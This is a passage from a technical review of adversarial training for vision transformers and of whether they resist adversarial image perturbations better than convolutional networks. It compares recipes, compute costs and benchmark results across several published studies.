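### What a training step costs

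An attack with K gradient steps needs K forward and backward passes through the network, and updating the weights needs one more. Ordinary training needs only that last pass, so ten-step PGD makes each training step take about eleven times as much compute. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used ten steps on CIFAR-10 but only five on ImageNet, where training was also cut to 10 epochs (passes through the training set). *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) mostly used a single step, which takes only twice as much compute as ordinary training. On 64 cores of Google's TPUv4 chips, training took 19.5 hours for a model with 26 million parameters and 39 hours for one with 104 million.

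Training against an attack with too few steps may limit a model's robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues worked mainly with XCiT, a ViT variant in which attention runs between feature channels instead of between tokens. After one-step training, the large XCiT-L12 was more accurate than the medium XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD (52.22% versus 51.50%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (43.78% versus 45.24%). Retraining XCiT-L12 with two-step attacks raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%.

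One-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. In *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), one small ViT reached only 19.32% accuracy under AutoAttack after one-step training, compared with 36.90% after two-step training.

Another way to reduce compute is to drop the inner attack. Rodriguez-Munoz et al., in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalise the size of the loss gradient on unaltered images, which limits how fast a small change to the image can raise the loss. On ImageNet, this gave 52% robust accuracy using 60% of the compute of adversarial training with three-step PGD, which gave 56%.

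### Taking the augmentation out

The usual recipe for training a ViT on clean images comes from DeiT and relies on heavy data augmentation. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out part of an image. These methods compensate for the ViT's lack of built-in locality. When Debenedetti and colleagues used this recipe for adversarial training, XCiT-S12 reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. A ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function had reached 35.51% in earlier work. Someone comparing only these two results would have concluded that the transformer was unsuited to adversarial training.

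To find out whether the recipe was to blame, they trained 32 models on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, including one for each of the 16 combinations of the four augmentations. They then carried the best settings over to the full dataset, adding one change at a time:

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| + budget rises from zero over 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
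| + only flips, crops and colour changes | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Robust accuracy rose by 13 points with no loss of clean accuracy, and more than nine of those points came when the heavy augmentation was removed. The changes were made cumulatively, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one alone. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every update, may help mainly because the model needs another form of regularisation once the augmentation is gone.

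The same recipe makes ordinary training worse. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training and clean accuracy after ordinary training, for both the usual heavy recipe and the light one. ConvNeXt is a modern CNN, and PoolFormer is a transformer-like network that replaces attention with simple averaging.

| Model | Adversarial, heavy | Adversarial, light | Ordinary, heavy | Ordinary, light |
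|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70 | 41.78 | 80.53 | 78.96 |
| DeiT-S | 32.70 | 37.90 | 74.61 | 73.38 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08 (collapsed) | 44.44 | 79.87 | 77.70 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08 | 34.72 | 76.84 | 75.74 |

All four models do better with the heavy recipe in ordinary training and the light one in adversarial training. PoolFormer kept the old weight decay because training collapsed with the larger one. The largest gain was for a CNN that had failed to train at all, so the benefit is not limited to attention-based models. The light recipe also helps DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues had prevented its training from collapsing by phasing in the heavy augmentation gradually, which gave 35.50%, while the light recipe reaches 37.90%. Under an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, XCiT-S12 improved from 29.38% to 39.94%.

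Debenedetti and colleagues offer two explanations. One is capacity. A network that must classify every point within the budget around every image already has a hard task, and distorted images use up capacity without improving generalisation in return. Their other explanation concerns the strength of the attacks during training, which they measured as

dₖ = (Lₖ − L₂₀₀) / L₂₀₀

where Lₖ is the loss after k steps of PGD and L₂₀₀ the loss after 200 steps. If one step raises the loss to 2.0 and 200 steps raise it to 2.5, d₁ is −0.2, and the training attack falls a fifth short of what a patient attacker would achieve. Throughout training, d₁ stayed closer to zero for XCiT with the light recipe than for ResNet-50. With the heavy recipe it was far from zero, so the one-step attacks used in training were feeble and the model learned little from them. This is a correlation across a handful of models,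 and a better-trained model could be the cause of the effective attacks as easily as their consequence. But it agrees with the XCiT-L12 result, in which a stronger training attack alone added nearly four points.

### Starting the attack gently

Mo and colleagues instead started with weights from ordinary training on ImageNet, then trained adversarially, mostly on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Without pre-training, a ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 reached only about 30% robust accuracy, even on the training images. Pre-training raised the final AutoAttack score by about 16 points on average, but using ten times as much pre-training data (ImageNet-21K) gave no further improvement.

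The ViTs also needed gradient clipping. At the start of adversarial training, the gradient of a ViT's loss with respect to its weights explodes, and one oversized update can ruin the model. Limiting the gradient's norm to 1 raised ViT-Base's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, to 48.33%. Swin-B trained successfully without clipping, and clipping made little difference to two ResNets.

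Mo and colleagues disagree slightly with the light recipe on augmentation, since they found CutMix and MixUp helpful. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the pair raised results by 0.7 points for ViT-Base and 1.6 for Swin-B; in the 100-class tests of Debenedetti and colleagues, it lowered them by one point. Both groups found RandAugment harmful. The remaining difference could come from the pre-trained weights, the size of the dataset or the optimiser, because Mo and colleagues preferred plain stochastic gradient descent to the AdamW optimiser that most ViT recipes use. Neither study separates these causes.

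Their own contribution consists of two changes to the attack used in training. Attention Random Dropping (ARD) works on the attack's gradient. A transformer block adds the output of its attention module A to its input z, so the gradient passing back through this part of the block is multiplied by

u · ∂A/∂z + 1

where the 1 comes from the direct connection that bypasses attention. In normal backpropagation u is always 1. ARD sets it to 0 at random in each block, with a probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first epochs. The forward pass stays the same. In a ViT that classifies from the [CLS] token, attention is the only route from the patches to the prediction, so with every u at 0 no gradient reaches the pixels and the "attack" is just PGD's random starting noise. The true attack gradient returns as the dropping fades.

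Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) resets a share of the patches to their original pixels before each PGD step. This share falls from 1 to 0 during training. While it is 1, every step starts again from the unaltered image, so the final perturbation comes only from the last step. With the step size of 2/255 that Mo and colleagues used on ImageNet, the attack then uses half the perturbation budget of 4/255.

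Both methods are therefore ways of starting with a weak attack and strengthening it, much like the rising budget in the light recipe. Mo and colleagues report these results on ImageNet:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Plain adversarial training | 62.34 | 28.81 |
| ViT-Base | + ARD and PRM | 69.10 | 34.62 |
| Swin-B | Plain adversarial training | 73.33 | 37.91 |
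| Swin-B | + ARD and PRM | 74.36 | 38.61 |

The gain was much larger for ViT-Base (5.8 points) than for Swin-B (0.7 points), and results on CIFAR-10 suggest why. There the two methods raised ConViT-S, a ViT variant with a soft preference for local patterns, from 30.60% to 48.85%, because the model had barely learned without them. ViT-Base, which had trained well without them, rose only from 49.06% to 50.03%, and nearly all of that gain came from PRM. A gentle start seems to matter most for models that would otherwise start badly, and a bad start still strongly affects the result after only 10 epochs on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues also tuned the length of the warm-up for each model on CIFAR-10, while the baseline had nothing to tune, and they did not test whether gradually increasing the attack budget would work as well. The experiments therefore support warming up the attack, but they are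 weak evidence that the warm-up needs to involve attention or patches.

### Pre-training on masked and attacked images

Ordinary pre-training teaches a ViT to classify clean images. Xu and colleagues instead pre-train it on a task that includes an attack. Their method builds on the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides most of an image's patches and trains a network to fill them in. The network consists of an encoder, which is the ViT that will later classify images, and a small decoder, which tries to rebuild the whole image from the encoder's output.

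For each image, MIMIR uses one step of PGD to compute a perturbation that increases the reconstruction error, since the model has no class scores to attack at this stage. It then hides 75% of the perturbed image's patches. The encoder turns the remaining patches into features, from which the decoder must reconstruct the clean image. This requires the encoder to preserve information about the image while discarding the perturbation. After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues remove the decoder, attach a classification layer to the encoder, and begin ordinary adversarial training.

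The loss has a second term:

loss = ‖x − x_re‖² + λ · I(x + δ, z)

Here x_re is the reconstruction, the squared difference stands for the mean squared error, and λ is 0.00001. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because mutual information is hard to compute for images, Xu and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion as a statistical substitute.

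Their argument for the penalty runs as follows. Let F be any classifier trained on clean images, and let p be the probability that F gives different labels to the attacked image and to its reconstruction. If the encoder removes the attack, p should be high, since F is fooled by the one and not by the other. For ten equally common classes, an inequality due to Fano gives

log₂ 10 − H(p) − p · log₂ 9 ≤ I(x + δ, z)

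where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The left side is 3.32 bits at p = 0 and falls to zero at p = 0.9. A small I therefore rules out a small p, so penalising I pushes the two labels apart.

But the reconstruction's label can differ from the attacked image's label and still be wrong. At p = 0.9 the two labels are unrelated, and an encoder that erased everything would satisfy the bound perfectly. Only the reconstruction term prevents this. Xu and colleagues add that the penalty should remove only information about δ, but they derive this by assuming that the perturbation is independent of the image. That would hold for one fixed perturbation applied to every image, but not for PGD, which computes a new perturbation for each image.

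The case for the penalty therefore rests on experiments. Xu and colleagues built up their ImageNet result step by step for ViT-S, a model with 22 million parameters. APGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

| Pre-training | Attack in adversarial training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-step PGD | 100 | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| Ordinary classification | 1-step PGD | 100 | 67.04 | 33.70 |
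| MAE on clean images | 1-step PGD | 100 | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| MAE on attacked images | 2-step PGD | 100 | 69.96 | 36.90 |
| MIMIR | 1-step PGD | 100 | 71.02 | 37.22 |
| MIMIR | 2-step PGD | 100 | 70.78 | 38.16 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD | 100 | 68.78 | 42.86 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD | 300 | 71.00 | 46.10 |

With two-step PGD in both cases, the penalty adds 1.3 points. Replacing PGD with APGD adds 4.7, and tripling the epochs adds another 3.2. More than half of the total gain of 14.7 points therefore comes from better adversarial training after pre-training. Ordinary pre-training adds only 2.3 points here, compared with the 16 that Mo and colleagues measured on the small datasets. Their gain was presumably larger because pre-training also gives a CIFAR-10 model a million extra photographs.

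Results for ViT-Base show how much training length matters. The table combines the runs of Mo and colleagues with others that Xu and colleagues list. The passes column is the number of epochs multiplied by one more than the number of attack steps, which roughly measures the compute adversarial training uses per image.

| Training of ViT-Base | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
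|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, plain | 10 | 5 | 60 | 62.34 | 28.81 |
| Mo and colleagues, ARD and PRM | 10 | 5 | 60 | 69.10 | 34.62 |
| EasyRobust, a software library | 120 | 3 | 480 | 70.64 | 43.04 |
| Ordinary pre-training, then APGD | 300 | 2 | 900 | 74.10 | 50.30 |
| MIMIR, then PGD | 100 | 3 | 400 | 75.68 | 52.96 |
| MIMIR, then APGD | 300 | 2 | 900 | 76.32 | 54.28 |

MIMIR gains four points over ordinary pre-training with the same number of passes. That number excludes MIMIR's own pre-training, which takes 800 epochs at two passes each. Because the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches, this is very roughly equivalent to 400 full passes, plus the decoder's compute. On this estimate, the shorter MIMIR run would use slightly less compute in total than the 900-pass APGD run and still score higher.

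The advantage disappears against the best earlier models. Swin-B reached 56.16% in earlier work and 55.90% with MIMIR. Swin-L reached 59.56% in earlier work and 59.68% with MIMIR, a difference of six of the 5,000 test images. But MIMIR needed fewer epochs of adversarial training for these results, 150 and 100 instead of 300.

### Data, scale and the best scores so far

Larger models are more robust under the same recipe. With the light recipe, XCiT's robust accuracy rose from 41.78% at 26 million parameters to 45.24% at 46 million and 47.60% at 104 million, although the largest model was trained with the stronger attack. Clean accuracy levelled off at about 74%, eight or nine points below the same networks with ordinary training.

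The highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet that Xu and colleagues report is 59.68%, for a Swin-L with 78.62% clean accuracy. This may not be the record, because their comparison leaves out the larger models from AdvXL, a 2024 method that extended adversarial training to datasets collected from across the web. The only AdvXL model they include is a ViT-Base, which has 53.0% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. For the ViT-Base of Mo and colleagues, the gap between the two tests was 3.3 points. A similar drop would put AdvXL's ViT-Base near 50% under AutoAttack, below MIMIR's 54.28%.

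The answer is clearer for CIFAR-10, where a CNN from 2024 led the RobustBench leaderboard for a budget of 8/255 in April 2026, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. With an add-on, this network had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the add-on reduced that to 73.10%. The leaderboard's newest entries dated from 2024, so it may be missing later results.

All the leading CNNs there are WideResNets, residual networks with extra-wide layers, and most of them trained on synthetic images. (In their names, the first number is the depth and the second the width.) A selection from the leaderboard:

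| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 87.33 | 60.73 | 2021 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50 | 63.38 | 2021 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic, from a better diffusion model | 92.44 | 67.31 | 2023 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, from a better diffusion model | 93.25 | 70.69 | 2023 |
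| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 | 2024 |
| XCiT-L12 | ImageNet pre-training, no synthetic images | 91.73 | 57.58 | 2022 |

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training overfits them badly. A generative model can supply millions more. The robust accuracy of the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, rose by almost seven points between 2021 and 2023. The better result used 20 million generated images, while another run used 100 million, so the quality of the images evidently matters as well as their number. Other details of the training also changed, so not all of the gain is due to the images.

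XCiT-L12 is the best transformer on the leaderboard, in 44th place and 16 points behind the leader. Most of this gap can't be attributed to the transformer architecture, because nobody on the leaderboard trained a transformer with hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a smaller synthetic set with XCiT-S12. Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone gave 39.49% robust accuracy, adding synthetic images gave 47.88%, and adversarial pre-training on ImageNet without synthetic images gave 56.14%. They report no run that combined ImageNet pre-training with synthetic images. A WideResNet-28-10 that also used ImageNet pre-training instead of synthetic images scored 54.92%, slightly less than XCiT-S12.

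### What changes inside the model

Debenedetti and colleagues examined adversarial perturbations to see what a ViT learns differently under adversarial training, which robust accuracy doesn't show. They attacked adversarially and normally trained versions of XCiT-S12, rescaled the perturbations to the full range of colour values, and gave them to three ordinary classifiers without the photographs. The classifiers' top five guesses included the photograph's true class in 40% to 50% of cases for the adversarially trained model, but in less than 1% for the normally trained one. An attacker apparently has to alter the shapes that define the object to fool the robust model, whereas the changes that fool an ordinary model look like noise.

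Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internals in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, but what they call adversarial fine-tuning involves no attacker. They trained a pre-trained ViT-Base further on 10,000 ImageNet images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at one of three strengths. This omits the inner maximum in the adversarial training formula, so the model is trained on typical damage rather than the worst case.

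After training on the strongest blur, accuracy on 1,000 newly blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The improvement didn't carry over from blur to noise or from noise to blur, so such training may not help against a deliberate attack, whose perturbations differ from both.

To follow a prediction through the layers, Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the [CLS] vector after every layer, as though the network ended there. The correct class ranked first at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models than in the original, and this was clearer for blur than for noise. With the strongest corruption, the fine-tuned models outperformed the original in the middle and later layers. Corrupted images made attention more concentrated in the early layers and more diffuse in the later ones. Fine-tuning on blur made attention in the later layers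 less diffuse, but for noise there was little difference by the end of the network.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on a layer near the end of the network. These break the layer's activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers then measured how similar the active features were for an image and its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was almost the same before and after fine-tuning, so they conclude that the model may have improved without learning fundamentally different features. But the test covers only one layer, and two models can produce the same similarities with different dictionaries. The result also may not hold for training against PGD, given how much the perturbations of XCiT changed.

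## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

In 2021, several groups attacked ViTs and CNNs that others had trained, and reported that the transformers were more robust. Critics replied that the models differed in size and training as well as in architecture. The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the results than about the results themselves. Which architecture is more robust depends on the attack budget, whether the models had adversarial training, and what counts as training two different architectures in the same way.

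### The early case for transformers

Shao and colleagues downloaded trained models and kept the settings their designers had chosen. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) compared a smaller selection of models, including MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches like a ViT but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) used a wider range of attacks.

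| Study | Main ViTs | CNNs | ℓ∞ budgets | Main attacks | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L (49, 87 and 304 million parameters) | Nine, from ShuffleNet (2 million) to VGG16 (138 million) | 0.001 to 0.01 | 40-step PGD, AutoAttack | 1,000 |
| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B and ViT-L | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with and without extra pre-training | 0.1/255 to 3/255 | 20-step PGD, FGSM | A set from a 2017 NeurIPS contest; 100 for attacks by queries |
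| Aldahdooh and colleagues | ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L | ResNet50 (23 million), ResNeXt50 (25 million), VGG16 | 1/255 to 4/255 | 10-step PGD, AutoAttack | 1,000 that every model classified correctly |

The main ViTs in all three studies were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, but few of the CNNs had comparable extra data. ViT-B also has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

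A selection of Shao and colleagues' results at the smallest budget, 0.001, shows both the advantage and how unevenly transformers share it:

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, sharpness-aware training | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 |
| ViT-S | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 |
| ViT-B | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| DeiT-S | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 |
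| ResNet18 | 70.0 | 24.9 | 14.3 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| Swin-B | 82.3 | 38.8 | 2.4 |

The plain ViTs clearly beat every CNN here, but Swin-B, also a transformer, did worse than all the CNNs. Shao and colleagues attribute this to Swin's local attention windows. The budget of 0.001 is also tiny, and at 0.01, or two and a half grey levels, AutoAttack reduced every model's accuracy to about zero. Training affects robustness too. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack by 20 points without extra data, nearly as much as the 23-point gap between the ordinary ViT-B and VGG16.

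How robust the newer designs appear depends on the attack. ConvNeXt-S borrows features such as larger filters and GELU activations from transformers, and Shao and colleagues conclude that such borrowing helps CNNs catch up. Their PGD results support this, but under AutoAttack ConvNeXt-S scores no better than VGG16, a much older CNN. The PGD figure is also uncertain, because their frequency study gives 15.9% instead of 42.4% for the same test. The 15.9% and the entries beside it exactly match the model's AutoAttack results, so a copying error seems likely.

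Benz and colleagues also found ViTs more robust. Under PGD at 0.3/255, ViT-B misclassified 63.6% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3%. At 1/255 the figures were 97.5% and 99.5%, both too close to 100% to show much difference. They also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted label and searches for the smallest change that keeps the label wrong. The changes it found had an ℓ2 size of 3.98 for ViT-B and 1.74 for ResNet-50. This test used only 100 images, but vanishing gradients cannot explain the difference, because the attack doesn't use gradients.

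Benz and colleagues report an exception at the smallest budget, 0.1/255, where some ViTs and Mixers looked weaker than CNNs. A ViT-L trained only on ordinary ImageNet misclassified 44.9% of the attacked images, against 35.8% for ResNet-50. However, they counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, even if the model also misclassified the unaltered image. The ViT-L got 20.8% of the clean images wrong and ResNet-50 only 7.0%. If those images stayed wrong under attack, the attack itself added 24.1 points for the ViT-L and 28.8 for ResNet-50, so the exception disappears. The same subtraction removes it for the large Mixer.

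Aldahdooh and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only images that all the models got right. They too concluded that ViTs were more robust than CNNs, and extended the claim to hybrids that add modules for learning local detail. Shao and colleagues' results don't support that claim for hybrids in general. One of their hybrids, T2T-ViT-14, kept 12.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the ResNets. Aldahdooh and colleagues' AutoAttack runs are better evidence than their PGD runs, because their PGD was also weak. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a colour value starting from the unaltered image could reach the limit only if its gradient never changed sign.

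Bhojanapalli and colleagues emphasised pre-training more in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021). They used FGSM and PGD at 1/255 to attack models pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the study found that ViTs trained on enough data were more robust than CNNs of comparable capacity.

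Shao and colleagues disagree about the cause. A ResNet-50 with pre-training on 940 million images scored 8.1% under AutoAttack, less than the 13.2% of a similar network without it. Benz and colleagues' figures also suggest a small role. For ViT-B at 0.3/255, pre-training on ImageNet-21K reduced errors under PGD from 68.3% to 63.6%, but it had already reduced errors on clean images by about five points. Pre-training seems to have made the model more accurate without making its correct answers harder to overturn. (Pre-training before adversarial training is a different matter, and there it can help a great deal.)

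### Fine detail and repeated stripes

Shao and colleagues explain the gap by the kind of detail each network uses. Any image or perturbation can be written as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies are rapid ones, such as edges and fine texture. They argue that CNNs learn high-frequency patterns that happen to go with certain labels in the training data, and that an attacker can alter these patterns with very small changes.

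To test this, they computed ordinary PGD perturbations, split them by frequency, and added only one part to the image. At a budget of 0.01, the high-frequency part left ResNet50-32x4d with 3.3% accuracy and ViT-B with 33.4%. The low-frequency part left them with 59.0% and 55.8%, respectively. A ViT that took its tokens from a ResNet's features was more like a CNN, with 7.3% accuracy under the high-frequency part and 79.0% under the low-frequency part.

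The result fits the explanation, but the low-frequency filter kept only a 32 × 32 block of the 224 × 224 frequency components (about 2%), whereas the high-frequency filter kept 192 × 192 (73%). Shao and colleagues also filtered each perturbation after PGD had finished. An attack restricted to low-frequency changes from the start might do much more damage to a ViT. The experiment therefore shows which part of an ordinary attack does the harm, but not how well each model resists an attack designed for one frequency range.

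Benz and colleagues filtered photographs to test how much each model relied on high frequencies, which carry fine detail. CNNs lost accuracy faster than ViTs when the filter removed fine detail, and ViTs lost it faster when only fine detail remained. MLP-Mixer followed the CNN pattern, but its robustness generally lay between that of the CNNs and the ViTs, so reliance on high frequencies can't fully explain the differences in robustness.

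Benz and colleagues suggest that shift invariance also makes CNNs easier to fool. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it tends to recognise a feature wherever it appears. They trained three small networks of nearly equal size to tell apart two pictures, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an ℓ2 change of 12.55 to fool the CNN, 25.06 for a fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT. The attack drew faint stripes all over the picture to fool the CNN, but mainly one stripe in the centre to fool the fully connected network. Because the CNN responds to a stripe anywhere in the picture, an attacker can presumably combine the effects of many weak stripes.

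Two training pictures are very little evidence for this idea, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague. The measured distances may also be too large. DDN, another attack that looks for the smallest change, gave a distance of 59.99 for the ViT, more than twice what was enough for Carlini–Wagner.

### One DeiT against one ResNet

Both explanations assume that architecture causes the gap. Bai and colleagues doubted this, because earlier studies had compared large ViTs with small CNNs and trained them differently. They instead compared DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with 25 million, training each for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone. The two models reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%.

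Bai and colleagues matched the models' size, data, training length and clean accuracy, but each model kept most of its own training recipe. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser, with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix because it overfits without strong augmentation. Bai and colleagues did shorten DeiT-S's usual 300-epoch schedule and remove some other regularisation.

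Before adversarial training, DeiT-S was slightly more robust than ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. Both fell to zero at 4/255. With so many images, the 4.3-point lead at 0.001 is too large to be chance, but it is only a quarter of the 17-point gap that Shao and colleagues found between DeiT-S and ResNet50-32x4d at that budget. Differences in training and in the ResNet variant could explain much of the discrepancy.

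Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially with one-step PGD at 4/255. ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but DeiT-S collapsed to about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Attacked images that had also gone through three strong augmentations were too hard for DeiT-S to learn from. They fixed this by increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion strength from 1 to 9. DeiT-S's accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

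With that repair, DeiT-S beat the standard ResNet-50 by nine points under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues then changed one component of the ResNet, its activation function, from ReLU to the GELU that DeiT already used:

| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
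| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The change removed the whole gap. The remaining difference of 0.01 points is five images in 50,000.

ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU's slope changes smoothly, rising only from about 0.49 to 0.51 as the input moves from −0.01 to 0.01. This matters because the one-step attack used in training relies on its gradient staying accurate over the whole step. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU's abrupt change in slope weakens adversarial training. Someone who compared only the standard ResNet-50 with DeiT-S could easily have attributed nine points to attention when they came from the activation function.

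Shao and colleagues report a similar result in their own appendix. They adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs at a budget of 8/255. With PGD training, a pre-trained ViT-B reached 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and a WideResNet-34-10 reached 48.4%. With TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, the scores were 49.2% and 49.3%. The ViT was more accurate on clean images but no longer had a large advantage under attack.

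Bai and colleagues also tested patch attacks on models trained without adversarial training. Their texture-patch attack pastes textures from a dictionary onto the image, in this case as four patches covering at most 10% of it. Under this attack, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They suspected that data augmentation explained the gap, since CutMix resembles the attack. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix alone raised its accuracy to 49.1%. RandAugment and CutMix together gave 52.4%, and all three of DeiT's augmentations gave 48.6%. With ten patches, the best ResNet-50 was still 5.6 points more accurate than DeiT-S.

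This explains the ResNet's poor initial result, but Bai and colleagues did not train a DeiT-S without CutMix, so we don't know how much CutMix contributed to the transformer's score. The tie also does not hold for all patches, since Gu and colleagues' gradient-optimised patches fooled DeiT more easily than they fooled a ResNet trained with the same recipe.

### The same augmentation for 49 networks

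Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, also tried to train the models in the same way, and concluded that transformers do resist attacks better. Their benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 existing architectures, including ViT, DeiT, Swin, ResNet and MLP-Mixer. They trained each one on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation of crops, flips and colour changes. They used SGD for CNNs, and AdamW for transformers and Mixers because these fail to train with SGD.

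The main score is worst-case robustness, the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under each of nine attacks. ViT, DeiT and the related ViTAE were the three most robust families at the smallest perturbation budgets, such as 0.5/255 for ℓ∞ attacks. Swin behaved more like a CNN.

Bai and colleagues' tie and Tang and colleagues' win for transformers look contradictory, but they come from different experiments:

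| | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD for the CNN, AdamW for the transformer | SGD for CNNs, AdamW for transformers |
| Augmentation | Strong for DeiT-S, light or none for ResNet-50 | The same light augmentation for all |
| Clean accuracy | 76.8% for DeiT-S, 76.9% for ResNet-50 | 66.7% for ViT-B, 76.3% for ResNet-50 |
| Adversarial training behind the main conclusion | Yes | No |
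| Budget behind the main conclusion | 4/255 | Smallest budgets, including 0.5/255 |
| Images counted | All | Only those classified correctly before the attack |

Like RobustART, Bai and colleagues found the transformer more robust without adversarial training and at a very small perturbation budget. They found a tie only after adversarial training, when both models could withstand a budget 16 times larger. RobustART's architecture ranking doesn't cover that case.

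The scoring also favours the less accurate model. Suppose two models each classify 15 of 100 images correctly under attack, but one classified 67 correctly before the attack and the other 76. Both have 15% robust accuracy, yet Tang and colleagues' method gives them 22% and 20%. This does not explain the whole lead. ViT-B's worst-case score at the smallest budgets was 22.3%, which is 14.8% of all images. The large CNN WideResNet-101-2 scored 9.6%, so even with perfect clean accuracy it could not have classified more than 9.6% of all images correctly under attack.

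Keeping augmentation equal also meant training ViT-B with augmentation that suits it poorly. With the augmentation normally used for ViTs, its clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.1%, while its worst-case score fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Measured over all images, rather than only those it classified correctly before the attack, the score fell much less, from 14.8% to 14.0%, so the heavier augmentation mainly added correct answers that attacks could easily overturn.

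Changing the attack or the size of the perturbation budget can reverse which architecture is more robust. Under PGD, DeiTs were more robust than ResNeXts, a family of CNNs, at a budget of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViTs were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM.

The two groups also reached opposite conclusions about ordinary damage such as noise, blur and fog. Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S better than ResNet-50, and Tang and colleagues found CNNs better than ViTs. Both used ImageNet-C, which measures errors on damaged images relative to an old reference network. On Tang and colleagues' scale, where higher is better, the figures are:

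| Model and training | Score on damaged images |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues | 42.1 |
| ResNet-50, Tang and colleagues | 41.4 |
| DeiT-S with strong augmentation, Bai and colleagues | 52.0 |
| ViT-B with light augmentation, Tang and colleagues | 30.0 |
| ViT-B with its usual augmentation, Tang and colleagues | 41.5 |

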